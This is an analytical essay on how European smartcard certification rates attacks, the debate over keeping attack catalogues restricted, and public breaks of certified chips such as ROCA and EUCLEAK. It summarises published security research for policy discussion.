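If an attack matures after a chip is certified, it leads to the certificate being cancelled only if the chip fails a reassessment. The Commission's rules then allow the certification body to issue a new certificate with a different scope. Until someone starts a reassessment, a chip that passed just before the attack matured can keep a certificate that an identical chip could no longer get.

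The maturity rule also lets the authorities tighten the scoring without amending EU law, as a new version of the guide would require, because a maturity date takes effect under the existing guide. Eurosmart (2024) called the amendment process cumbersome. The faster route is useful when attackers are improving quickly, but vendors may get less warning. Eurosmart (2025) asked the Commission to make clear that new technical documents apply only once they are published. The maturity rule has no similar publication requirement, and the transition rules for documents do not clearly cover an evaluation that is under way when an attack matures.

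Evaluators make a similar judgement about analysis software. A laboratory that writes complex software for an attack can count either the software as bespoke equipment or the time and expertise it took to write, but not both. It can keep doing this for other chips as long as it considers the software beyond the state of the art. The laboratory makes that judgement first, but doubtful cases go to JHAS under the Joint Interpretation Library's edition and to the "relevant ECCG level", meaning the group of national authorities, under ENISA's.

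### Private know-how and the trusted system

An attack's score has to reflect how hard the attack would be for someone outside the evaluation laboratories. A laboratory that has carried out an attack ten times may need only three days for the eleventh, but its evaluators should not record three days. ENISA therefore tells evaluators to distinguish between procedures available inside the laboratory and those available outside it, especially when they test a series of similar products.

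This rule stops a laboratory's skill from counting against the chips it tests. Without it, the most experienced laboratory would record the shortest times and the lowest scores, and vendors would have a reason to choose a less capable one. Laboratories would also have less reason to practise difficult attacks.

The weakness of this scoring is that evaluators have to guess what outsiders can do. They can follow academic papers and equipment prices, but a criminal group with a working method has no reason to announce it. Until an attack matures, evaluators score it as if every outside attacker still had to invent it. This overstates the difficulty for any group that has already developed the attack in secret, a particular problem when the possible attackers include states. The guide offers little help with the related question of how to credit findings from a previous evaluation. It requires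 evaluators to take time and expertise into account but says general guidance is not possible.

Under a separate rule in the guide, a vendor's secret information keeps its classification when it is shared for an evaluation within the trusted system of certification bodies and laboratories. To get a certificate, the vendor has to show source code and design documents to the laboratory and the certification body. If this counted as distributing them to outsiders, their classification could fall from critical to restricted, and an attack that needed them would lose four points in identification. Vendors would then have a reason to give evaluators as little as possible. The same rule applies to open samples. The special report that one laboratory prepares for another, for use in evaluating a composite product, is also left out of the rating.

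The two editions justify this exemption differently. The Joint Interpretation Library's edition relies on mutual trust, and defines a trusted system as one in which all the certification bodies trust each other. ENISA's edition relies on the official authorisation of laboratories and certification bodies, which is supposed to check that they can protect confidential material. Authorisation suits a scheme that admits private certification bodies, since these may not know each other well. In both editions, the score stays the same however many authorised people see a document, although each of them adds some risk of a leak.

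The exemption covers information about the chip and samples of it, not attack methods, but the rule on private know-how probably has the same effect for methods. When laboratories discuss a technique in JHAS, more people learn of it, but it remains unavailable to anyone outside the laboratories, so the discussion alone should not lower a chip's score. The score falls when the certification bodies set a maturity date. If discussion alone lowered the score, a vendor might oppose discussing any attack that could break its chip.

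### Open samples

An open sample can run any test software the evaluators choose, and may have some protections switched off. Vendors can also supply samples with known secrets, for which the evaluators know or choose the key. Both kinds of sample save a lot of time. For example, evaluators attacking a finished card with a laser have to try a huge number of combinations of beam width, energy, position and timing, and the card may disable itself when it detects the attempts. On an open sample, they can scan the chip for weak spots with their own program and then return to the finished card.

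Real attackers do not normally have these samples, so the evaluators calculate the score twice. In one calculation they estimate the effort an attacker would need without the samples. In the other they score what they actually did and add points for the samples, with more points for samples that the vendor protects better. A sample distributed under a non-disclosure agreement adds 2 points, while one that may never leave the vendor's organisation adds 9. The samples are included in the score because an attacker might steal them or persuade an insider to hand them over.

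The lower of the two totals normally counts. If the evaluators reach 30 points with an open sample and estimate 34 without it, the chip is scored at 30 and fails. ENISA expects the two totals to be close and requires further analysis if they are not.

The calculation without open samples decides the result when three conditions hold: the attack would not be practical without the sample, the sample is not publicly available, and the vendor formally states that users cannot access the function it provides. The attack then counts as not practical and the chip passes, but the chip needs a reassessment if the vendor later changes that statement. This rule keeps a chip from failing because of an attack that only the evaluators could perform, but it relies on them correctly estimating the difficulty for an ordinary attacker. A wrong estimate may cause a good chip to fail or a weak one to pass.

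Vendors also have to consider what the guide calls sibling products, which are similar chips already on the market with fewer protections or more functions. An attacker might buy a sibling and use it in place of the open sample. This matters for machine-learning attacks, in which the attacker first trains a model on a device whose key is known and then uses the model against the real target. If a sibling is freely available, the evaluators have to lower the points for the open sample. They still award 2 points if the sibling is on sale but nobody outside knows it can serve as a substitute.

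Sensitive open samples now earn 5 points and critical ones 9, up from 4 and 6 in Lomne's 2016 table. When the calculation with open samples determines the result, the same attack using a critical sample can therefore score three points more. The increase may reflect how hard it is to steal a well-guarded sample. It also gives vendors more credit for guarding their samples, and could turn a score of 28 into a pass without any improvement to the chip.

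To limit unnecessary requests, the laboratory must explain which attack it plans and estimate both totals before it receives any samples. The certification body and the vendor must agree. The guide tells them to refuse a laboratory that routinely asks for open samples. Laboratories must also keep track of what they learned from open samples in earlier evaluations. If that knowledge helps with a new chip, they must carry the points over, so the attack does not look easier than it was.

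### How the parties settle a score, and who gains from the date

The certification body makes the final decision on a disputed score. Before that, if the vendor disputes a well-supported extrapolation, the laboratory must run extra tests. It must also inform the certification body and count the work separately, so that the extra tests do not use up time set aside for other attacks.

In the probing example, the vendor would probably challenge the claim that adapting the mature attack takes under a week. It could ask the laboratory to demonstrate the whole attack on the real chip. If the work took over a month, the chip would pass. The vendor pays for the laboratory's time, so it would probably have to pay for the extra tests, but these would usually cost much less than redesigning a chip.

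A vendor cannot regain the points for invention this way once the attack has matured. The choice of date therefore matters more than most disputes over a single score, because it affects every product the attack applies to. The guide does not discuss who gains from an early or late date, but the scoring makes some of those interests fairly clear.

A vendor with a vulnerable chip wants the attack to count as known from a late date, so it has time to finish pending certifications and design a replacement. It also has a reason to submit products before that date. A competitor whose chip already resists the attack wants an early date. These interests can change with each new attack, so vendors do not always unite against early dates. But if an attack works on nearly every chip on the market, almost all vendors will want more time.

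Laboratories also have mixed interests. The laboratory that invented an attack may want recognition, and an early date would give it an advantage while its rivals learn the technique. But its customers are vendors, who will be unhappy if it makes their chips fail. A laboratory that cannot yet perform the attack has reason to prefer a late date, which would give it more time to learn how.

A certification body that waits too long to count an attack as known may certify a chip shortly before criminals break it, which would damage trust in its other certificates. If it acts too early, it will fail chips because of an attack that hardly anyone can perform. It may also have to deal with governments and banks that have already issued millions of cards with the affected chip. They want accurate warnings about new attacks, but many would also like to avoid replacing the cards.

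A certification body cannot easily set an early date on its own for treating an attack as mature. If the French body treated an attack as mature while the German body still counted the effort of inventing it, the same chip could fail in France and pass in Germany. Harmonisation prevents this, but a body that wants an early date must persuade the others, and the most reluctant member may determine how long that takes.

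It therefore matters who takes part in the discussion. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's edition, JHAS harmonises the dates, and its members include vendors and laboratories as well as certification bodies. The vendors and laboratories know best how hard the attack is, but they also have the most to lose from an early date. ENISA's wording would allow the public authorities to harmonise dates without them. The authorities would probably still ask the same experts, because few other people could judge whether an attack that took two specialists over a month last year now takes one of them a week.

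## Whether attack methods should be kept restricted: three positions

The number of points given for a month of expert work is public, but only insiders can check whether a particular attack takes an expert a month. They use a confidential document, which *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies* (Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues) calls "Attack Methods for Smart Cards and Similar Devices". The smartcard industry wants to keep such catalogues confidential, while many academic researchers think the secrecy makes chips worse. A certification scheme for cheaper chips has published its own catalogue, but it contains little about the invasive attacks that matter most for smartcards.

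Three kinds of secret are at issue: the design of a chip, a general method for attacking chips, and a script for breaking one particular chip. Someone can consistently want designs published and scripts suppressed, and several of the arguments below hold for one kind but not another.

### The case for restriction

Eurosmart gives the industry's view in its *Response to the Public Consultation on the Revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act*, which says attack catalogues contain "highly sensitive information (e.g. attack methods) that must remain appropriately protected". It doesn't explain why, but the main reasons follow from how companies make, sell and test smartcards.

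One argument for restriction is that nobody can patch a card's silicon. A software company can often send users a fix within weeks of learning of a flaw, but a card issuer may have to replace the cards. The Joint Interpretation Library puts the normal life of a card generation at three to five years. If a laboratory published a new attack, recently issued cards could stay exposed for most of that time.

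Issuers can limit the damage without replacing anything. A bank can block a card, lower its spending limit or watch for odd transactions. Such measures work well for bank cards but poorly for passports, and worse still for any system in which many chips share a key.

Restriction also denies attackers scripts that can save them most of the work. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), the published catalogue mentioned above, has a worked example of a fault attack on a chip's start-up checks. An expert needs up to a month to find the attack, but with the expert's script, a merely proficient attacker can repeat it on another device within a day. Despite this saving, the points fall only from 11 for identification to 9 for exploitation, because the scale assigns more points to a day of exploitation than to a day of identification.

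Publishing an attack script can weaken a certified chip's security, although the rating guide already assumes a shared script. A chip can pass with most of its points from the identification phase, which later attackers can skip once the script is public. The certificate would stay valid even though an attack no longer required most of the effort counted in the rating.

A better objection is that the general methods in a catalogue, unlike scripts, still have to be adapted to a particular chip. Publishing a general way past a shield, for example, mostly helps people who are already skilled. Eurosmart's argument is therefore much stronger for scripts than for general methods. The confidential catalogue is probably somewhere in between, since it contains detailed descriptions and rating examples but has to apply to many products.

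The last reason is that publishing the catalogue could make it less useful. Vendors and laboratories already give information away to competitors when they share an attack, and they would have a strong reason to share less if criminals could read it too.

This is plausible, but outsiders cannot measure it, and Eurosmart's response gives no figures on how many attacks companies bring to the group or how much detail they share. Some companies have also benefited from openness. *Tamper Resistance* reports that IBM documented the architecture of its bank security modules from the beginning, and that Intel and Arm published the core of their protected computing systems. Researchers found attacks on all of them and mostly disclosed them responsibly, and the products improved. However, those companies published designs rather than accounts of their own failures. Some of the attacks were also on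 programming interfaces, which are easier to fix than the chips in cards already issued.

Ross Anderson, who wrote that chapter, is a critic of secrecy, yet he opens it with a concession from the security specialist Brian Gladman. Gladman thought the closed world was still "a long way ahead of the open world" in one area only, the difficult task of building encryption systems that stay secure when people misuse them or a component fails. His view counts against the idea that closed groups always fall behind, but it doesn't prove that secrecy produced the lead, since money and experience could have produced it.

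A closed system still needs somebody to check it. Eurosmart wants mandatory penetration testing for products at the "high" assurance level, and peer review among the authorities that issue certificates. It complains that the Commission's proposed replacement for the Cybersecurity Act drops an explicit requirement for peer reviewers to check those authorities' technical expertise. Without that requirement, Eurosmart warns, there would be two kinds of "high" certificate, depending on whether reviewers had checked the issuing authority's expertise. This is a serious problem for the restricted model, because the public can't check the tests and the quality of a certificate depends on the insiders who can.

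### The case for publication

Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of military cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Replacing a leaked key is much easier than changing a design that is already in millions of devices. *Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations* (Bronchain and Standaert, 2020) applies the principle to chips. It describes academic work as an attempt to base security on mathematics and physical assumptions, "without relying on the secrecy of the countermeasures implemented".

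The principle strictly covers designs, but it extends fairly naturally to attack methods. If a chip is safe only while attackers don't know a certain technique, that technique is in effect a secret key that nobody can change.

Defenders of restriction can reply that no chip meets this standard, and that a certificate only concerns the effort an attack takes. Finding out how to carry out the attack is part of that effort, so the scoring should count it. This is a fair reply, but knowledge is a less reliable barrier than the others because a secret can lose all its value within a day, while the price of equipment such as a focused ion beam falls over years.

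Anderson's argument is more practical. He writes that almost none of the real attacks on smartcards used inside information, and that most began with someone probing or measuring a card bought at retail. Yet the industry kept chip layouts secret, vetted staff and made developers sign non-disclosure agreements, which raised its costs. Secrecy can also hide plain mistakes. One card he and his colleagues tested was supposed to generate a new pair of keys on request, but it produced the same value every time.

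Much of this history comes from before the industry took testing seriously. Anderson says that companies in the early years did not attack their own products, which outsiders eventually broke. Visa and others have specified penetration testing since the late 1990s, and JHAS now gives laboratories a common list of attacks, so old failures are weak evidence about the present system. Anderson responds that the incentives are still wrong, because a sensible vendor will choose the laboratory that gives it the easiest evaluation.

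Buyers can't easily correct this. Anderson calls security chips a market for lemons, economists' term for one where buyers can't tell good products from bad. Most buyers choose the cheapest product with the right certificate, so a vendor gets little reward for doing better. In one of his examples, a smartcard had a Common Criteria evaluation at level 6 out of 7, but the evaluation covered only the operating system, and the chip underneath had no real defence against probing.

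Publishing the tests would help if even a few researchers, consultants or rival vendors read them and said publicly when an evaluation had left something out. Not every bank would need to read them. Many buyers never would, and Anderson himself thinks the main users of evaluated products care more about showing due diligence than about reducing risk.

A public test can still be weak. The US standard FIPS 140-3 relies on a published international standard for its side-channel tests, so a buyer can find out exactly what a laboratory has to do. Azouaoui and colleagues say this approach minimizes costs and sets the bar "rather low". They think Common Criteria comes closer to testing against the best attacker one could realistically expect, even though its list of attacks is confidential. European buyers therefore probably get a better test, though they know less about it.

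### What an open design revealed

The argument for outside scrutiny has some experimental support. The French agency ANSSI released an open-source version of AES, the standard encryption algorithm, with several defences against side-channel attacks. The program stores a sensitive byte $x$ in disguised form as

$$C(x) = (r_m \otimes x) \oplus r_a$$

where $r_m$ and $r_a$ are random numbers, $\otimes$ is a special multiplication for bytes and $\oplus$ combines them bit by bit. Since the random numbers change with each encryption, a measurement of the disguised byte alone should reveal nothing useful. The program also shuffles the order of its operations.

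ANSSI's preliminary tests detected no dependence on secret data in up to 100,000 measurements. Bronchain and Standaert then recovered the full key with fewer than 2,000. Because they could read the code, they could attack each defence separately. They recovered $r_m$ completely, found that parts of the program had little or no shuffling, and worked out most of the order in the shuffled parts, leaving only the weaker protection of $r_a$. The measuring equipment cost a few thousand euros, according to Azouaoui and colleagues.

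Supporters of publication can argue that open code let two outsiders find a weakness that a standard first check had missed. The same experiment can also be used to argue for restriction, because hiding the code would have made the attack much harder. Azouaoui and colleagues accept this, writing that an attacker is unlikely to be able to target each defence separately without knowing the implementation. Their group includes academics, employees of the chipmaker NXP and the card maker Idemia, and a member of a French government security office.

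The experiment provides limited evidence about certification and cannot show how much a three-month AVA_VAN.5 evaluation would miss. ANSSI never claimed that the program would pass an evaluation, the chip was an ordinary microcontroller, and the preliminary test was only the kind a laboratory might run first. Evaluators of a real smartcard would also have the source code.

Azouaoui and colleagues propose a method that would give evaluators much of the benefit of openness. An evaluator would first try to break the chip with every advantage, including the full design, control of the keys and, where the product allows it, the ability to switch off defences. The evaluator would then remove these advantages gradually and estimate how much harder the attack became. This resembles the double calculation for open samples in the rating guide, but applies the idea to the whole evaluation. A closed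 scheme could adopt the method without publishing anything, since only the evaluator needs the design.

A chip earns points for keeping its design secret, so a vendor that published the design could make the chip fail an evaluation it would otherwise pass. Bronchain and Standaert say schemes therefore favour "security by obscurity". Applying Kerckhoffs's principle strictly would mean scoring every chip as if its design were public, but the authorities would then have to lower the pass mark or accept that many current products would fail.

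Bronchain and Standaert also explain why researchers rarely test certified chips. Researchers would first have to spend a long time working out how a closed product operates, and journals give little credit for that. Even if they followed responsible disclosure practices, lawyers might well block publication. Most published side-channel attacks on commercial devices therefore involve products with little or no protection. The scarcity of testing weakens the argument that certified chips must be secure because few researchers have reported breaking them.

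### Publishing in tiers

There are options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. GlobalPlatform released its catalogue in December 2025 for anyone to copy and share. The catalogue supports PSA Certified, a scheme that tests the most trusted part of chips for connected devices such as household gadgets and industrial sensors. The scheme's evaluations have a fixed length and mainly cover attacks that can spread through software, although the higher levels include more physical attacks.

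GlobalPlatform takes its points table almost unchanged from the JHAS guide, leaving out open samples, the "multiple experts" level and a few other refinements. It uses an attack's total points to decide whether a chip must resist it. Level 2 covers attacks scoring up to 15, Level 3 up to 20 and Level 4 up to 24. A chip fails if the evaluator shows it is vulnerable to even one attack in the range for its level.

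Fault injection shows how much more the PSA catalogue discloses than the public guide for smartcards:

| On fault injection | Joint Interpretation Library guide | PSA Certified catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| What a fault can do to a chip | Detailed list | Shorter list |
| Complete attack scenarios | None | Several, in outline |
| Points for each factor | None | Yes, with reasons |
| How a laboratory might test for it | Refers readers to certification bodies | Short examples |
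| Settings that work on a named product | None | None |

The worked scores make the catalogue useful to a chip designer. In one version of the start-up attack, the attacker uses a fault to obtain a key that every device shares. This attack scores 13, because anyone who has the key can attack other devices in under an hour. If there is no shared key and the attacker must repeat the fault on each device, the score rises to 20. A designer can see that removing the shared key puts the attack outside the range that Level 2 covers. The same page gives a would-be attacker very little help with a real chip.

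Publication also exposes mistakes. In its example of an attack that needs two successive faults, GlobalPlatform awards 6 points for up to a week of exploitation, but its own table gives 4, so the total should be 21 instead of 23. Its entry on opening a chip and probing its memory describes a proficient person repeating the attack but uses the points for an expert. With the points for a proficient attacker, the total would be 28 instead of 30. Neither correction changes the levels at which the attack must be considered. But in a scheme with a pass mark of 31, a two-point error could decide whether a product is certified. If the restricted catalogue contains similar errors, only the people with access can find them.

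That probing entry is also the least informative in the PSA catalogue, with a few lines of description and a table of points. The attack scores 30 points, well beyond Level 4, so the scheme does not need a fuller description. But a chip at AVA_VAN.5 has to resist attacks that score up to 30, so the published catalogue gives less detail in the range where smartcard laboratories need it most.

GlobalPlatform's example doesn't show whether publishing the JHAS catalogue would be safe. GlobalPlatform's reference list includes conference papers and blog posts on attacks that were already public, so a capable attacker probably learned little from it.

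If scores were published without methods, readers could check the arithmetic and see whether similar attacks got similar scores. But they couldn't check whether a probing attack really takes more than a month, because that requires knowing how to carry one out. Tiers would therefore make inconsistent scores much easier for outsiders to catch than wrong estimates.

### When secrecy helps defenders

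The economics of disclosure offers a way to decide what belongs in each tier. Publishing an attack method helps defenders who can use it to fix or avoid a weakness, but it also helps attackers who would not have found the weakness themselves. Secrecy is therefore most useful when few attackers would rediscover the method and defenders need a long time to respond.

Suppose hostile outsiders have the same chance, $p$, of discovering a secret method each year. The probability that they have found it within $T$ years is

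$$1-(1-p)^T$$

If $p$, the annual chance that attackers find the method, is 5%, they have about a 19% chance of finding it during a card generation that lasts four years, so secrecy will probably protect the cards for their whole life. If $p$ is 30%, the chance is 76%, and secrecy only delays attacks. When a vendor can fix a software flaw in a month, even a $p$ of 30% gives attackers only about a 3% chance of finding it before the fix, so it often makes sense to tell the vendor first and publish soon afterwards. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published a good estimate of $p$ for invasive attacks on smartcards.

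Restriction is most valuable for attacks that are hard to invent but easy to repeat. Few people will rediscover a method that is hard to invent, so secrecy is more effective. The case for secrecy is weaker if the method is also hard to repeat, because publishing it creates few new attackers.

A scheme could use the rating guide's subtotals for identification and exploitation to decide what to publish. An attack with 25 points for identification and 6 for exploitation would be a strong candidate for restriction. If identification scored only 8, many people could find the attack anyway, so there would be less reason to restrict it.

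These judgements would change over time. *Tamper Resistance* reports that anyone can rent a focused ion beam for about a hundred dollars an hour, and that skilled reverse engineers are now scarcer than the equipment. Cheap access makes know-how a larger share of the cost of an attack, which increases the value of keeping it secret. But it also lets more people find the methods by experiment, which makes secrecy less useful. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much a successful attack is worth.

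Critics of secrecy in software often worry that a vendor will ignore a flaw until it becomes public. JHAS reduces that problem by telling competing vendors and laboratories about an attack, and a vendor whose next chip is vulnerable may fail its evaluation. But vendors face this pressure only when a chip is evaluated or reassessed. Companies outside the group may not hear of the attack, and banks and governments that already hold vulnerable cards can't take precautions against an attack they don't know about.

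The authorities could meet some of these concerns by publishing an old entry once issuers had replaced the cards it threatened. Researchers could then compare the effort evaluators had predicted with the effort attackers had needed. Some old methods would have to stay secret for longer, because passports often outlast bank cards and newer chips may have inherited the same weakness. The maturity date would be a poor basis for deciding when to publish, since evaluators may treat an attack as established while most outsiders still don't know how to carry it out.

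### Two disputed facts

The camps disagree partly about whether closed evaluation catches the attacks that outsiders later find. If researchers rarely break certified chips with methods that evaluators missed, buyers lose little by not seeing the tests, but if they do so often, the closed group is missing attacks that wider publication might help it catch. Counting published breaks won't settle this, because legal risk and the lack of academic reward keep researchers away from certified products. It would be more useful to know, for each break, whether the laboratory had tried the attack and underestimated it or had never considered it.

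They also disagree about whether restriction slows attackers down. Eurosmart's position makes sense if a method stays inside the trusted circle for years before criminals or hostile states learn to use it. Anderson observed that real attackers started with cards bought at retail, which suggests that they could manage without the catalogue but doesn't show how much faster they would have been with it. A leak or an expert changing jobs could also shorten the delay by taking a method out of the group long before anyone rediscovered it.

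## Whether certified chips withstand what outsiders later find

Outsiders have publicly broken several certified chips since 2010, but nearly always through the cryptographic software supplied with the chip. They timed the software's calculations, measured the chip's electromagnetic radiation or studied the public keys the software produced. The best-known exception is Christopher Tarnovsky's attack on an Infineon security chip in 2010. He opened the chip, so his case is the most relevant to knowledge of how to carry out invasive attacks.

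A public break of a certified chip can mean that the evaluators did not know the method, that they skipped or underestimated it, or that the certificate did not cover the function that failed. Laboratories keep their evaluation reports confidential, so outsiders usually have to infer what went wrong.

### The invasive attack of 2010

Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, ran a consultancy called Flylogic in California. He attacked a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip that protects keys in a personal computer. According to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, he dissolved the chip's package in acid and used rust remover to help strip off layers of mesh wiring. He then placed a very small needle on the lines between the processor and its memory, where he could read the program's instructions unencrypted. He also had to avoid traps in the chip's software, and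 the work took six months.

GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) identifies the target as Infineon's SLE 66PE family and reports that the attack also required a focused ion beam workstation. Tarnovsky said the method would work on every Infineon chip with the same design, including those in satellite television equipment and the Xbox 360. He told GCN that he had reported the attack to Infineon about a month earlier and had not heard back.

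Infineon told reporters it had known during testing that this type of attack was possible, and that independent tests had found the attack took so much skill that it was unlikely to affect many users. If that is accurate, the evaluators knew about the method and judged it too difficult to matter. CBS News does not name the laboratory or the certificate, and reports no change to the chip's certification.

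### ROCA and the early timing attacks

ROCA, published in 2017, was a mathematical flaw, and exploiting it did not require access to the chip at all. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and the key is secure only if nobody can recover them. Infineon's software chose primes of the form

$$p = kM + (65537^a \bmod M)$$

where $M$ is a fixed product of small primes and only $k$ and $a$ vary. This left far fewer possible primes than there should have been. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed how to recover the primes from the public key alone. A 1,024-bit key would take less than three months on one processor core in the worst case. A 2,048-bit key would take less than 100 years, but an attacker can divide the work among thousands of cores.

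The faulty code dated from 2012 at the latest, so it went unnoticed for about five years. Some of the affected devices had Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+, an overall evaluation grade on a scale that runs to 7.

Infineon had not published its method for choosing primes, although the factoring technique was public. Evaluators with the source code should have found the method more easily than researchers who had to work backwards from keys. They may have considered the mathematics outside their remit. In a certification report for a later Infineon chip, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2024) states that it did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms, citing German law. That does not establish what the evaluators of the ROCA devices examined, but it shows how a certificate could fail to cover a flaw of this kind.

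Minerva, made public in 2019, was a timing flaw in ECDSA, a widely used digital signature method. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number, called a nonce. Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues (2020) found in *Minerva* that the time an Atmel smartcard chip took to sign depended on the length of the nonce, and they recovered the private key from about 2,100 timed signatures. The chip had a certificate under the American standard FIPS 140-2, so the case is weaker evidence about laboratories that follow the JHAS rules.

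*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar leak in an STMicroelectronics TPM certified at Common Criteria EAL4+. The mathematics for exploiting small leaks about a nonce had been public since 2001, so evaluators appear not to have applied known methods thoroughly enough in these cases, unless the certificates excluded the vulnerable functions.

In 2021 NinjaLab, a French company that tests secure chips, broke the NXP chip inside Google's Titan security key, a device for logging in to online accounts. The attack took about ten hours of measurements with physical access to the device, then about six hours of computation. The chip family was old by then. Roche, who worked on the attack, later said in a talk that it had last received a Common Criteria certificate in 2015.

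### How EUCLEAK worked

NinjaLab's next target was newer and still certified. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, extracted signing keys from the YubiKey 5, a popular login device with an Infineon SLE78 chip. The attack again exploited ECDSA. A signature consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$, and the chip computes the second as

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod N$$

where $k$ is the nonce, $h$ is a digest of the message, $d$ is the private key and $N$ is a public constant. Anyone who learns $k$ for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

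$$d = r^{-1}(ks - h) \bmod N$$

To sign, the chip has to compute $k^{-1}$, the inverse of the nonce. Infineon's software used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which does this through a series of divisions. How long the steps took depended on the numbers involved, and a small electromagnetic probe above the chip could detect the differences.

Infineon had tried to protect this calculation by having the chip multiply the nonce by a random number before inverting it, so the measurements revealed only the product. But the random number was short enough for an attacker to try every possible value, calculate the private key that each one implied and check it against the public key. Infineon fixed this by making the random number as long as the other numbers in the calculation.

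Roche first worked on a cheap smartcard made by Feitian, with a similar Infineon chip. Unlike the YubiKey, the card let him load his own program and choose the keys. It could also verify signatures. Verification uses no secrets, so developers may leave out some protections to save time, and Roche used verification to work out how the software operated.

The project took two years, with long pauses. Roche found no weakness in the main part of the signature calculation, but then noticed that the inversion took a variable amount of time. His first version of the attack did not work, and he abandoned the project in the summer of 2023. He returned to it early in 2024 and had broken the Feitian card by 21 March and the YubiKey by 5 April.

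The basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche used an oscilloscope worth about €30,000 more for the YubiKey measurements, but was confident the cheaper one would have been enough. An attacker needs a few minutes of measurements once the device is open. Roche's computation then took about a day, and he expected better software could cut this to under an hour.

The practical danger to most YubiKey owners was limited. A thief would have to open the device, repackage it to keep the owner from noticing, and take new measurements for each online account. Many accounts also require a password. Roche advised people to keep using the devices because they still protect against phishing, a far more common threat. But the chip was certified to resist a skilled attacker with physical access, and by that standard it clearly failed.

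### Whether evaluators should have caught the attacks

The points table in the public rating guide allows a rough comparison of Tarnovsky's attack with EUCLEAK. The illustrative scores below apply the current table to both attacks, on the assumption that each takes fewer than ten chips and relies on public information. CBS News does not report how long an expert with Tarnovsky's instructions would need to repeat his attack, so its score uses an assumed time of between a week and a month.

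| Factor | Tarnovsky: identification / exploitation | EUCLEAK: identification / exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | over four months 6 / under a month 6 | over four months 6 / under a week 4 |
| Expertise | expert 5 / expert 4 | expert 5 / proficient 2 |
| Knowledge and samples | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Equipment | bespoke 5 / bespoke 6 | specialised 3 / specialised 4 |
| Total | 32 | 24 |

Tarnovsky's attack scores 32 points, so a chip vulnerable to it could still have passed at AVA_VAN.5, even if the laboratory had known how to carry it out. If an expert could repeat the attack in under a week, the total would fall to 30 and the chip would fail at that level. A TPM has to reach only AVA_VAN.4 and would pass with either score. Infineon's claim that testers knew about the attack and accepted the risk is therefore plausible, and the break does not prove that the evaluation went wrong.

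EUCLEAK is much harder to excuse, because an attack rated at 24 points would make a chip fail both AVA_VAN.5 and AVA_VAN.4. Rating the second attacker as an expert would add two points, and evaluators might add two more for the Feitian card, but the total of 28 would still be too low to pass AVA_VAN.5.

The vulnerable function was also within the evaluations' scope. BSI describes Infineon's elliptic-curve software as part of the certified product, with countermeasures against side-channel attacks. BSI's guidance for evaluators includes a 2011 document on minimum requirements for testing such software, so laboratories knew of the general threat well before most of the evaluations that missed EUCLEAK.

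Evaluators had less warning about this calculation. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on the extended Euclidean algorithm, and quotes researchers who had described it as safe to the best of their knowledge. But evaluators could read the source code, which would have shown both the uneven timing and the short random number. The most likely explanation is that they knew about the danger and accepted a defence that was too weak, although they may never have examined it closely.

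None of these cases shows that JHAS lacked an important invasive technique. The side-channel and mathematical failures suggest that laboratories sometimes miss weaknesses in a particular product even when the general attack method is well known. Sharing more methods would only partly help, because someone still has to work out which calculation to examine.

### Fourteen years and about 80 evaluations

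Roche writes in his abstract that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 "highest-level" evaluations. The first certificate in his list dates from 2010, so the 14 years are correct. The number of evaluations is also about right, since his summary chart adds up to 77 certifications and his detailed tables to 83. Both include another 27 maintenance reports, which cover smaller changes to certified products.

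However, "highest-level" is an overstatement. The detailed tables show that 28 of the 83 certifications were for TPMs, which Roche himself notes were evaluated at AVA_VAN.4, leaving 55 at AVA_VAN.5.

Many of these evaluations also depended on earlier ones. The 83 certifications fall under only 35 certificate numbers, because vendors renew a chip's certificate as its software changes or the old certificate ages. For example, BSI describes its September 2024 certification of an Infineon chip as a renewal of one from 2023, and reports that the evaluators reused some of the earlier results. Reusing results is sensible when little has changed, but a mistake in the first evaluation can then persist through several renewals.

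The same laboratory may also have evaluated the same product more than once. All but two of the 35 certificate numbers are German, and TÜV Informationstechnik, a German laboratory, carried out the September 2024 evaluation. For a 2012 certificate, it had also evaluated an Infineon chip in Roche's list, according to the records collected by sec-certs. There were probably far fewer than 80 independent attempts to find the flaw. The laboratories' record therefore looks less bad, but a long list of certificates also offers less reassurance than it seems to.

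Other products relied on these chips. In the sec-certs records, 25 other certificates refer directly to that 2012 certificate, or 32 counting indirect references. Not all of those products were vulnerable, since large card makers such as Thales and Idemia usually write their own cryptographic software. But under composite evaluation, the laboratories that tested the finished cards had little reason to examine Infineon's software again.

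### What happened to the certificates

Roche told Infineon, Yubico, Feitian and the French and German cybersecurity agencies about EUCLEAK on 19 April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's software with its own, and released the new version on 6 May. Infineon had a working fix by 26 July, and Roche published on 3 September. Owners could not install the fix on YubiKeys they already had, and Roche says the same is true of most products with the vulnerable software.

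BSI told reporters in mid-September that the German identity card was not vulnerable. A BSI spokesperson later said in heise online's news report *EUCLEAK* that the analysis of other products was continuing. By then, BSI had issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected software. The first, dated 2 October, was at AVA_VAN.4, the same level as before (BSI, 2024).

The renewed chip certificate of 30 September is harder to interpret. It covers three versions of Infineon's elliptic-curve software that Roche lists for that chip, as well as a newer version, 2.09.002. BSI reports that no attack with high attack potential succeeded, provided users apply all the measures the developer requires. One possible explanation is that card makers may still use the older versions if they add their own protections. A buyer who looked only at the chip's name and grade would not learn which version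 a card contained or whether its maker had followed the developer's instructions.

BSI's list of documents for this evaluation also includes version 2.4 of the restricted catalogue, dated 2020 and marked confidential. The evaluation ended in September 2024, so a laboratory that relied on the written catalogue could have been working from a four-year-old text, although JHAS members may learn of new attacks through meetings long before the catalogue changes.

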